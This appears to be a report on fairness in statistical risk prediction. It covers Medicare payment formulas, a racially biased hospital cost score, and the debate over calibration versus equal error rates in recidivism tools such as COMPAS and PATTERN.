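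The Medicare formula is a linear regression that adds up dollar amounts for a person's age, sex, circumstances and diagnoses. *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level* (Johnson, 2026), a presentation for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare (MedPAC), gives the example of a 74-year-old woman. Her age and sex contribute $4,170, diabetes with complications adds $1,753, and vascular disease with complications adds $4,804, so her predicted spending is $10,727 a year. Dividing this by the average of $10,558 gives a risk score of 1.016, which means her insurer receives 1.6% more than it would for an average member.

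Insurers have a reason to avoid a group if they are underpaid for covering it. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, describe a group whose members cost $10,000 on average but have predicted spending of $8,000. An insurer paid the predicted amount loses an average of $2,000 per member. Medicare Advantage plans have to accept anyone eligible in their area but can make themselves unattractive to people with expensive conditions, for instance by charging high fees for specialist visits. Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers do this by adjusting which drugs, services and doctors they cover. MedPAC's *Improving the accuracy of Medicare Advantage payments* (2022) argues that paying accurately for each condition, on average, weakens the incentive.

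### R-squared and predictive ratios

Health economists use two main measures to judge these formulas. R-squared is the share of the variation in individual spending that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (Y_i - \hat Y_i)^2}{\sum_i (Y_i - \bar Y)^2},$$

where $\hat Y_i$ is the predicted spending of person $i$, $Y_i$ the actual spending and $\bar Y$ the average. It is squared error on another scale, with 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The predictive ratio for a group $g$ is its total predicted spending divided by its total actual spending:

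$$PR_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} \hat Y_i}{\sum_{i \in g} Y_i}.$$

A ratio of 0.8 means that the formula underpays for the group by 20%. Subtracting 1 from the ratio $PR_g$ gives the subgroup bias $b_g$ as a proportion of the group's average spending.

The *Report to Congress* (2024) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, treats predictive ratios as the primary measure. An insurer covers many people, so errors for individuals don't matter if they balance out within the groups it enrols. Much of a person's spending also depends on accidents and sudden illnesses that no formula can predict, so even a good formula has a low R-squared.

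Good predictive ratios for a few groups can still hide large errors within those groups. From 1985 to 1999, Medicare adjusted payments for little more than age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and residence in an institution. The ratios by age and sex could be close to 1, yet R-squared was only 0.8%. Suppose half of all 70-year-olds cost $4,000 a year and half cost $16,000. A payment of $10,000 for each person gives a ratio of exactly 1 for 70-year-olds as a group, but 2.5 for the healthy half and 0.625 for the sick half. An insurer that attracts the healthy half gains $6,000 per member. Medicare's private plans did enrol healthier people than average, and research found that this increased total Medicare spending.

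Adding the main diagnosis from hospital stays to the formula in 2000 raised R-squared to 5.5%, and adding diagnoses from other visits in 2004 raised it to about 10%. A low R-squared is a useful warning that the formula may ignore differences between people that insurers can observe, but it doesn't show which groups insurers would want to avoid.

The choice of groups can also make a sound formula look biased. Congress requires CMS to report on people with very high and very low costs. If people are sorted by actual spending, any formula will appear to underpay for the top group, because that group includes people who fell ill unexpectedly that year. The lowest-spending tenth cost an average of $20 each and the highest-spending tenth $64,547. The formula introduced in 2020 predicted too much spending for the bottom eight tenths and too little for the top two. CMS therefore sorts people by predicted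 spending, which insurers could know in advance.

### Zink and Rose's constrained regressions

Zink and Rose tested whether changing a payment formula could eliminate underpayment for one group without lowering R-squared much. They took a random sample of 100,000 people aged 21 to 63 from a database of private insurance claims, and used age, sex and 62 categories of illness in 2015 to predict spending in 2016. The underpaid group, people with mental health or substance use disorders, made up 13.8% of the sample and cost an average of $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. Only 2.6% of the sample fell into the official illness categories for these disorders.

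Ordinary least squares guarantees balance only for groups with their own term in the formula, and this group had none. Its predictive ratio was 0.837, a shortfall of $1,872 per person. Zink and Rose compared five ways to reduce the shortfall:

- The average constraint minimises squared error among formulas whose average prediction for the group equals its average spending.
- The weighted average constraint sets a target between the group's average spending and the ordinary prediction.
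- The covariance constraint limits the covariance between group membership and the prediction errors.
- The mean residual difference penalty adds $\lambda$ times the squared difference between the average errors of the group and of everyone else. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
- The net compensation penalty adds $\lambda$ times the group's average shortfall.

The table shows the best version of each for the underpaid group, measured on people left out of the fitting:

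| | R-squared | Predictive ratio | Shortfall per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.9% | 0.837 | $1,872 |
| Mean residual difference penalty | 12.8% | 0.895 | $1,208 |
| Weighted average constraint | 12.6% | 0.964 | $411 |
| Net compensation penalty | 12.5% | 0.980 | $232 |
| Average or covariance constraint | 12.4% | 0.996 | $46 |

The two strictest methods removed 98% of the shortfall and lowered R-squared by half a percentage point, or 4% of its value. The average overpayment for everyone else fell from $293 to $4. The net compensation penalty needs careful tuning because it doesn't square the shortfall, so it keeps rewarding higher predictions after the shortfall is gone. When Zink and Rose tripled $\lambda$, the formula greatly overpaid for the group and R-squared fell to 9%.

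R-squared fell at all only because the formula still had no term for the group. Lowering everyone else's predictions by $293 and raising the group's by $1,872 would have reduced mean squared error by

$$0.138 \times 1872^2 + 0.862 \times 293^2 \approx 558{,}000.$$

If individual spending has a standard deviation of $20,000, this would add about 0.14 percentage points to R-squared.

Without such a term, the constrained regression had to raise payments for illnesses already in the formula. The amount for schizophrenia rose by 180%, the largest relative increase. Under least squares, predicted spending for people with schizophrenia already matched their actual spending on average in the training data, so the new formula must overpay for them. Since the total for the whole group is almost right, the formula must still underpay for many people whose disorders aren't in it. Insurers would have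 less reason to avoid the group as a whole, but could still gain by avoiding the people the formula underpays for.

Adding a term for the group would make the predictions more accurate, but insurers could then earn more by encouraging doctors to record these diagnoses more often. Zink and Rose also note that the necessary data may not be available.

The small loss of accuracy may not carry over to other settings. In one of Zink and Rose's simulations with 1,000 people, the average constraint raised a group's ratio from 0.70 to 0.99 but cut R-squared from 56% to −34%, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The group's bias in that simulation was larger than the standard deviation of the outcome, so removing it without a term for the group distorted many other predictions. In the insurance data, the bias was small compared with the differences in spending between individuals.

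### The Medicare formula since 2024

The current Medicare formula, which CMS introduced in 2024, has a higher R-squared than its predecessor but is not clearly more accurate for groups. It uses newer data and redefined illness categories. It has separate versions for six types of people living outside institutions, and R-squared rose for all six. The largest increase, from 9.9% to 15.9%, was for disabled people with partial Medicaid benefits, and the smallest, from 12.1% to 12.5%, was for older people with full Medicaid benefits. The comparison is imperfect because CMS fitted the two formulas to data from different years.

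CMS describes the predictive ratios as "on par with prior models" and attributes the differences for some groups to ordinary variation. Both formulas overpredict for people with the highest predicted costs and underpredict for those with the lowest. They also overpredict for people with six or fewer chronic conditions. CMS calls them accurate for people with seven or more, who make up 37% of the sample. But a regression's total predictions should match total spending in the data used to fit it, so the formulas must underpredict at least slightly for this sicker group.

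CMS calculated these ratios on the same people it had used to fit each formula. This makes the ratio close to 1 almost automatically for any condition with its own term, so groups that have no term in the formula provide a better test. For frail people, one such group, the formula underpredicts spending if they have difficulty with several daily activities, such as washing and dressing. It overpredicts spending for people who have no difficulty with these activities. For some plans that serve frail people, CMS corrects this by post-processing. It fits a second regression that predicts the difference between actual and predicted spending from the number of activities a person finds difficult, and adjusts the plan's payments accordingly.

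Errors can also cancel within a racial group. *Assessing the MA Risk-Adjustment Model's Accuracy Among Subpopulations*, an analysis by the consultancy Avalere, found that the Medicare formula underpredicted spending for Black and Hispanic people with five or more of the conditions it counts, and overpredicted spending for non-Hispanic White people with five or more. Among people with fewer conditions, the errors were reversed. A single ratio of predicted to actual spending for each race could therefore look satisfactory even though insurers had a reason to avoid the sickest Black and Hispanic patients.

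Another limitation is that CMS fits and tests the formula on people in traditional Medicare but uses it to pay for members of private plans. In September 2026, Johnson presented a preliminary test on the private plans themselves. Each plan submits a bid that reflects its expected cost per member. If risk scores captured every difference in members' health, dividing the bids by the scores would leave only other differences, such as efficiency and profit. After this division and an adjustment for geography, the bid at the 90th percentile was still 40% higher than the one at the 10th. The data don't yet show whether some plans are that much more expensive to run or the formula underpays plans with sicker members.

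Insurers can also change the formula's inputs. In Johnson's example, two plans have identical members, but one records more diagnoses, which raises its average risk score from 1.035 to 1.085. It can then spend $120 per member each month on extra benefits instead of $88. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that Medicare will spend 14% more on private plan members, a projected $76 billion, because they are healthier than their scores imply and their insurers record more diagnoses. CMS leaves diagnoses that are especially open to discretion out of the formula, although this can lower its predictive power.

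### Would machine learning reduce underpayment?

When Zink and Rose wrote in 2019, researchers had tried machine learning for these formulas, but no US programme used it. Johnson lists it as an option for Medicare and expects that it could improve prediction but would be harder to interpret. Johnson does not estimate how it would affect any group's payments.

I expect machine learning would help some groups and hurt others. A flexible model can learn that two illnesses together cost more than the sum of their separate costs. CMS now has to add such combinations by hand, as it does for diabetes with heart failure. Machine learning could therefore reduce underpayment for people with combinations that the regression omits. But boosted trees and random forests don't guarantee balance for each listed condition, as the regression does, so they could lead to underpayment for a rare illness that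 the current formula handles correctly. R-squared could rise in either case, and only predictive ratios on new data could show which groups had gained.

### A score that predicted cost and missed illness

Hospitals use similar predictions to fill places in care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. Its main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, followed between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors to consider for enrolment.

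The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year. It did not use race. It predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, the following year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

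Black patients, however, were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in blood sugar control alone corresponded to a 30% difference in the risk of death, according to earlier medical studies.

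Both findings can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and discrimination affect the care Black patients seek and receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

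### Why better cost predictions would not have helped

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of spending for a White patient and $2,000 for a Black patient, and a predictor gives every patient's future cost exactly. Its squared error is zero, and it is calibrated on cost for every group. If a hospital offers places in a care programme to patients with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, White patients qualify with four conditions, but Black patients need five.

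In general, write $C$ for cost, $H$ for the number of conditions and $k_g$ for the spending per condition in group $g$. Calibration on cost gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R = r, G = g] = r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R = r, G = g] = \frac{r}{k_g}.$$

The gap in illness at a given score depends on how $k_g$ differs between groups, not on how accurately the model predicts cost, so neither more data nor multicalibration on cost can close it.

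The commercial score was close to calibrated on cost. Correcting the remaining error would have raised Black patients' predictions by about 3% at the median and 4% in the top 5%, which would hardly have changed who qualified. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Adding race to a heart-risk score can correct its calibration, but adding it here would only have improved the prediction of cost, which was the wrong quantity to predict.

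Cost was an understandable target because the programme was partly meant to save money and cost is easy to measure. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

### Training on health instead of cost

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, they took the patients at or above the 97th percentile in a third of the data that they had kept for testing:

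| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to health nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The patients selected by the health model account for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which a care programme might reduce, as those selected by the cost model. But they account for a much smaller share of total costs, so a developer who judged the models by total cost alone would have rejected the health model.

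The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. Starting with the commercial score's selections, Obermeyer and colleagues repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. The calculation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, so 46.5% measures the size of the disparity and does not predict what a better model would achieve.

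Doctors could consider other information before enrolling patients, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Enrolling people at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too. Doctors can only record an illness in patients they see, so a group with less access to care may have more undiagnosed disease. A model trained on diagnoses would then still underestimate that group's needs. The blood tests and blood pressure readings in the study make the main finding more convincing, but they also come from patients who received some care. Ideally, a hospital would predict how much each patient would benefit from the programme. The health system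 in the study, like most, assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

The same difficulty affects payments to insurers, though less directly. An insurer has to cover its members' actual costs, so spending is a reasonable target for a payment formula. But if a group receives too little care, a formula with a predictive ratio of 1 for that group pays only for that low level of care. Zink and Rose acknowledge that their measures assume the spending data have no such biases. They mention an alternative in which researchers move money towards underpaid groups in the data before fitting the formula, so that it reflects a more desirable pattern of spending.

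### Changes since the study

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to retrain the model to predict an index that combined health with cost, using the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

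Obermeyer told TIME in 2023 that such problems were fixable, and that his team had worked with some of the companies involved and undone much of the bias. His account is not independent, and it covers only some developers. In testimony to the US Senate's finance committee, Obermeyer (2024) again blamed the problem on models that predicted costs when they were supposed to predict needs. He returned to the industry's progress since the study in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (KFF, June 2026), a podcast episode from a health policy research organisation.

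Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, warns that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist urges health systems to audit products for equity before buying them and to demand transparency from vendors. An audit of a score like this one would have to compare predictions with patients' health, because the original score would have passed a check against cost.

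## Recidivism scores: group calibration against equal error rates

American courts and prisons use recidivism scores, which estimate a person's risk of committing another crime, in decisions about bail, sentencing and release. A high score often leads to detention or a longer sentence, whereas a high prediction in health care usually brings help. Recidivism scores therefore do the most harm to people who are rated as dangerous but would not have reoffended. The dispute over COMPAS, the best-known of these scores, is about whether a given score should correspond to the same reoffending rate in every group or whether error rates should be the same in every group. No score can meet both standards unless the groups reoffend equally often or the predictions are perfect.

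### COMPAS and the 2016 dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by Northpointe, scores each defendant's risk of recidivism from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting scores above 4 as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

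Northpointe replied that a high-risk score had the same predictive value for both groups, meaning that the same share of high-scoring defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's analysis, found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Researchers in this debate call that property calibration, although a score from 1 to 10 is not a probability. Liu and colleagues call it sufficiency.

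Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analysed the same data, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, and its predictive value was about equal for the two groups at any threshold of 4 or higher. But the error rates differed at every threshold, including 7, which some critics of ProPublica preferred. A regression in the paper implies that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scores above 4.

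### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Suppose a group of $n$ people has base rate $p$. Let $FNR$ be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low-risk score, and $FPR$ the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk score. The high-risk people then include $np(1-FNR)$ who reoffend and $n(1-p)FPR$ who do not. The predictive value $PPV$ is the share who reoffend, so there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ non-reoffenders for every reoffender among them:

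$$n(1-p)\,FPR = \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\; np\,(1-FNR).$$

Dividing by $n(1-p)$ gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR).$$

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people, both with a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4:

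| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| – with a high-risk score | 300 | 180 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| – with a high-risk score | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high-risk reoffend. But the group with the higher base rate has more people labeled high-risk, and so more false positives. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them are false positives.

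In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the predictive value was 59.1% and the false positive rate was 23%, which together imply a false negative rate of about 47%. If Black defendants had had the same predictive value and false negative rate, the difference in base rates alone would have raised their false positive rate to 38%. That increase is about two thirds of the gap between the two groups' false positive rates. The rest is associated with the lower false negative rate among Black defendants.

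Raising the threshold for Black defendants could equalise the false positive rates. But with the predictive value held at 0.591, the identity implies that their false negative rate would have to rise to about 0.7, so the tool would miss around seven in ten Black defendants who reoffend.

### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity applies once a threshold has divided people into high and low risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the probabilities themselves. They consider three conditions:

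- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, but that score can't tell people apart.

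A short calculation shows why. Let $m_0$ be the average score of a group's non-reoffenders and $m_1$ the average score of its reoffenders. If the group has no subgroup bias, its average score equals its base rate $p$:

$$(1-p)\,m_0 + p\,m_1 = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-p)\,m_0 = p\,(1-m_1).$$

If two groups have the same $m_0$ and $m_1$ but different base rates, both can have zero subgroup bias only when $m_0 = 0$ and $m_1 = 1$, which is perfect prediction. The argument does not require full calibration, so weakening calibration to zero subgroup bias does not avoid the conflict.

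When the score is calibrated within the group, both sides of the last equation equal the group's Brier score. Among people with a score of $r$, a share $1-r$ do not reoffend, so they contribute $r(1-r)$ to the left-hand side. Their average squared error is also $r(1-r)$. The average score of non-reoffenders is therefore the group's Brier score divided by $1-p$. In the two-group example that opened the report, the best possible predictor has a Brier score of 0.17 in A and 0.25 in B. It gives people without the outcome an average prediction of 0.24 in A and 0.50 in B, even though it is calibrated in both groups. As long as the score stays calibrated, the only way to lower the average score of a group's non-reoffenders is to predict that group's outcomes more accurately.

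Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. This result covers any method of estimating risk, including a judge's own estimates, so replacing the algorithm with human judgement would not avoid the conflict. The theorem is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a model close to the best possible predictor must violate separation when base rates differ.

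### Keeping calibration and equalising one kind of error

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked whether a calibrated score could also equalise just one kind of error between groups, such as the average score of non-reoffenders. It sometimes can, but if nobody can improve the score for the group with the larger error, the only way to do so is to make the score worse for the other group.

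Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-served group with that group's base rate. Suppose non-reoffenders have an average score of 0.25 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 0.20 in a group with a base rate of 0.3. Replacing every score in the second group would raise its non-reoffenders' average from 0.20 to 0.30, so replacing half of them raises it to 0.25. The score is still calibrated, but half of the group's members have lost their individual predictions. The group's Brier score rises from 0.14 to 0.175, and nobody in the other group benefits.

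The other kind of error also becomes more unequal between the groups. Before the change, reoffenders' scores averaged 0.75 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. Afterwards, the average for reoffenders in the second group is 0.42. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can equalise the chosen error while making smaller errors overall.

Even this was impossible for COMPAS, because matching the average score of Black non-reoffenders would have required scores for white defendants that were less informative than giving each of them the base rate. In an experiment on predicting income, equalising false negatives between men and women was possible but widened the gap in false positives. In another, on heart disease, the two age groups started with almost equal weighted error rates, so the method changed little. For criminal justice, Pleiss and colleagues recommend collecting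 more data or better features for the group with larger errors.

### Scores that overstate women's risk

COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but recidivism scores can be miscalibrated for some groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that scores which ignore sex overstate women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. The feature-only predictor in the opening example had the same flaw, because it gave members of A and B the same number even though their risks differed.

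Chouldechova cites early evidence on the PCRA, a tool that federal courts use in supervising people after conviction. The tool appeared to be calibrated by race but, in a study subtitled *The cost of treating women like men*, not by gender.

Separate scales for men and women can avoid the problem. PATTERN, the risk tool for people in federal prisons, uses different points and thresholds for men and women. Among people released in the 2019 fiscal year, 59% of the men and 56% of the women it rated medium risk reoffended within three years. Among those it rated low risk, 31% of the men and 34% of the women did.

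### PATTERN and race

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Department of Justice to create PATTERN and review it every year. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes. It has one scale for general recidivism (any new arrest or return to federal prison, except for minor traffic offences) and another for violent recidivism. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release or transfer for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk.

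The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. Over three years, the AUC for general recidivism was 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women. For violent recidivism, it was 0.770 for men and 0.745 for women. The review calls any AUC above about 0.71 strong.

The review's counts also show how many men at each risk level reoffended:

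| Men, general recidivism | Minimum | Low | Medium | High | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 32% | 63% | 80% | 0.799 | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 7% | 30% | 55% | 76% | 0.753 | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 31% | 58% | 76% | 0.768 | 23% | 39% |
| Native American | 12% | 56% | 78% | 87% | 0.734 | 41% | 25% |
| Asian | 3% | 20% | 53% | 80% | 0.860 | 12% | 37% |

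(The error rates count medium and high risk together as a prediction of reoffending. Some cells are small. Only 34 Native American men were at minimum risk, for instance.)

Native American men rated low risk reoffended about as often as Black men rated medium risk (56% against 55%), which the AUC of 0.775 does not show. Yet a low rating can qualify a man for the extra credits if his rating for violent recidivism is also low, while a medium rating cannot.

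The review also found that, among men with the same score on the general scale, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men. The pattern was similar for women. Black women were 7.9 points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score, and Native American women were 11.1 points more likely.

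These figures compare each group with white people, and PATTERN produces points rather than probabilities, so the figures do not show whether the scores are too high or too low in absolute terms. The direction of the difference also depends on the outcome being predicted. On the violent scale, Black men were 4.9 percentage points *more* likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, so making the same adjustment to every scale would improve some and worsen others.

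The current version of PATTERN, 1.3, dates from 2022. The most recent review is from August 2024, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The report notes that racial bias had persisted since the previous version and that overprediction for Black men and women had worsened. In 2022, the Justice Department moved the boundaries between risk levels, which reduced racial differences in the ratings. But officials told GAO that they had not found an ideal solution to the remaining bias.

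Everyone in the 2024 review had left prison before PATTERN took effect in January 2020, so researchers calculated their scores from old records. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee the credits that depend partly on PATTERN ratings.

### Equal scores as equal evidence

The main moral argument for calibration is that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone who receives it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration by group, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. If the scores are calibrated, a judge can apply one threshold and hold every defendant to the same standard of risk.

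The philosopher Brian Hedden defended this position in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with a thought experiment. People in two rooms each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses that chance and ignores the room. If most coins in room A rarely land heads and most in room B usually do, then among coins that land tails, the predictor wrongly forecasts heads for a larger share in room B than in room A. Similarly, a perfect heart-risk predictor flags a larger share of the healthy people in a mostly old group. Hedden argues that the predictor treats nobody in room B unfairly, because it uses the only relevant fact about each coin. He concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates. The thought experiment rules out every statistical criterion he considers except calibration within groups.

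The example is convincing, but it leaves out much of what makes recidivism scores controversial. Nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending, and past discrimination may have affected the records that a score uses. A difference in error rates can therefore be a reason to look for unfairness, even if it does not prove it.

Miscalibration can also harm people directly by leading them to make worse decisions. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, imagine a film recommender whose scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Enjoying a film is worth +1, disliking it −1, and skipping it 0, so a user should watch any film with more than a 50% chance of pleasing them. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a woman who follows the scores gains 0.25 per recommendation on average. A man whose scores are all 0.2 too high watches films with as little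 as a 30% chance of pleasing him, and his average gain falls to 0.21.

Equal error rates would not prevent this. Men and women could watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the men's films might each have had a 10% chance of pleasing them and the women's a 40% chance. The men would then lose 0.8 per film on average and the women 0.2. A user who knew about the miscalibration could correct for it, but a judge who did so would have to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's group.

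### Calibrated scores that discard information

One objection is that a score can be calibrated but ignore facts that would separate people within a group. The group-only predictor did this by giving everyone in group A a 30% risk. A judge who detained everyone with a score above 25% would detain the whole group, including the half whose risk is 10%. The lender in the example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly refuses loans to creditworthy applicants.

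This shows that calibration is not sufficient for fairness, though it may still be necessary. Comparing the score with a more informative one or testing it for multicalibration can reveal the problem, but only if the data include the facts that distinguish the group's members.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Another objection is that the data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics for 2015 in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people counted as non-reoffenders may therefore have committed crimes that police never traced to them. If police are more likely to catch offenders in one group, a score calibrated for arrests is miscalibrated for crime.

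Suppose police arrest 60% of reoffenders in one group and 40% in another, and never arrest an innocent person. People with a 24% risk of arrest then have a 40% risk of reoffending in the first group and a 60% risk in the second. A score that predicts arrest gives them the same rating, although those in the less heavily policed group are more likely to reoffend. As with health costs, predicting the recorded outcome more accurately would not correct this error.

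The objection is sound, but it applies equally to error rates. A false positive is someone with a high score and no recorded arrest, so unequal policing distorts the false positive count too. The objection is therefore a reason to find a better outcome measure, whichever standard of fairness one prefers. The National Institute of Justice is exploring reconviction as an alternative to rearrest, and this change might reduce some of the differences between groups. Reconviction would exclude arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but it would still depend on whom the police decide to arrest.

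Unequal policing could also make PATTERN's bias larger than the review suggests. If police are more likely to arrest Black men than white men who behave the same way, the general scale overstates Black men's actual offending, relative to white men's, by more than 6.6 points.

### Who bears the errors

The objection closest to ProPublica's is that calibration ignores who suffers from the mistakes. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives high-risk people the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then

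$$(t_{\max} - t_{\min})\,(FPR_{\text{Black}} - FPR_{\text{white}}).$$

If defendants scored as high-risk were sentenced to twelve months and the others to none, the COMPAS error rates would mean that Black non-reoffenders served about two and a half months more on average than white non-reoffenders. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap in error rates. The odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black non-reoffenders as for white non-reoffenders, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

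The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that predictive accuracy is mainly about what to believe, while fairness is about how to act. A judge with an accurate risk estimate must still decide how many unnecessary detentions to accept to prevent one crime. For Hellman, a difference in error rates matters when it means that this tradeoff depends on a person's group. The usual reply is that a single threshold on calibrated scores already applies the same tradeoff to everyone, and that the error rates differ only because more members of one group are above the threshold. As Loi and Heitz note, Hellman does not claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, so her view is compatible with the coin example.

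Loi and Heitz offer their own case in which a lack of calibration is fair. A judge uses different risk thresholds for men and women to equalize their error rates. People labeled "high risk" then reoffend at different rates depending on their sex. But if the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, men and women who would not reoffend face the same chance of that harm.

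Loi and Heitz's conclusion that neither sex is worse off holds only among people who would not reoffend. Suppose the false positive rate is 25% for both sexes, and 50% of men and 30% of women would reoffend. The judge then wrongly keeps 12.5% of all the men and 17.5% of all the women in prison. The case also starts from calibrated scores and changes only the thresholds, so it does not show that miscalibrated risk estimates are harmless.

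For COMPAS, equal error rates would also give a high-risk label a different meaning for each race. If Black defendants had the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, 70% of the Black defendants labeled high risk would reoffend, compared with 59% of the white defendants with that label. Whether this difference is acceptable depends on what the label is used for. Chouldechova suggests that unequal predictive values may sometimes be preferable when a high score brings a harsher penalty. When a high score brings extra support, as a high PCRA score is meant to, people wrongly rated as low risk miss out on it.

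With PATTERN, the two standards conflict for some groups but not others. Its general scale overpredicts reoffending for Black men relative to white men, and Black men also have the higher false positive rate, 41% against 19%. By the identity, Black men's false positive rate would be 31% if medium and high ratings were as reliable for them as for white men, without the scale missing more reoffenders. Correcting the miscalibration would therefore narrow the gap in false positives. The standards conflict for Native American men. The scale underpredicts their reoffending, so correcting it would raise their scores and their false positive rate, which is already 41%.

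## Tests on many datasets, on language models and in production

COMPAS and the hospital cost score became famous because researchers found problems with them, so they can't show how often an accurate model is miscalibrated for some group. Studies that test many models on many datasets give a better idea. Well-trained models for ordinary tables of data usually have little group miscalibration to correct. Large image and text models have more, and risk estimates from language models can be far off for everyone.

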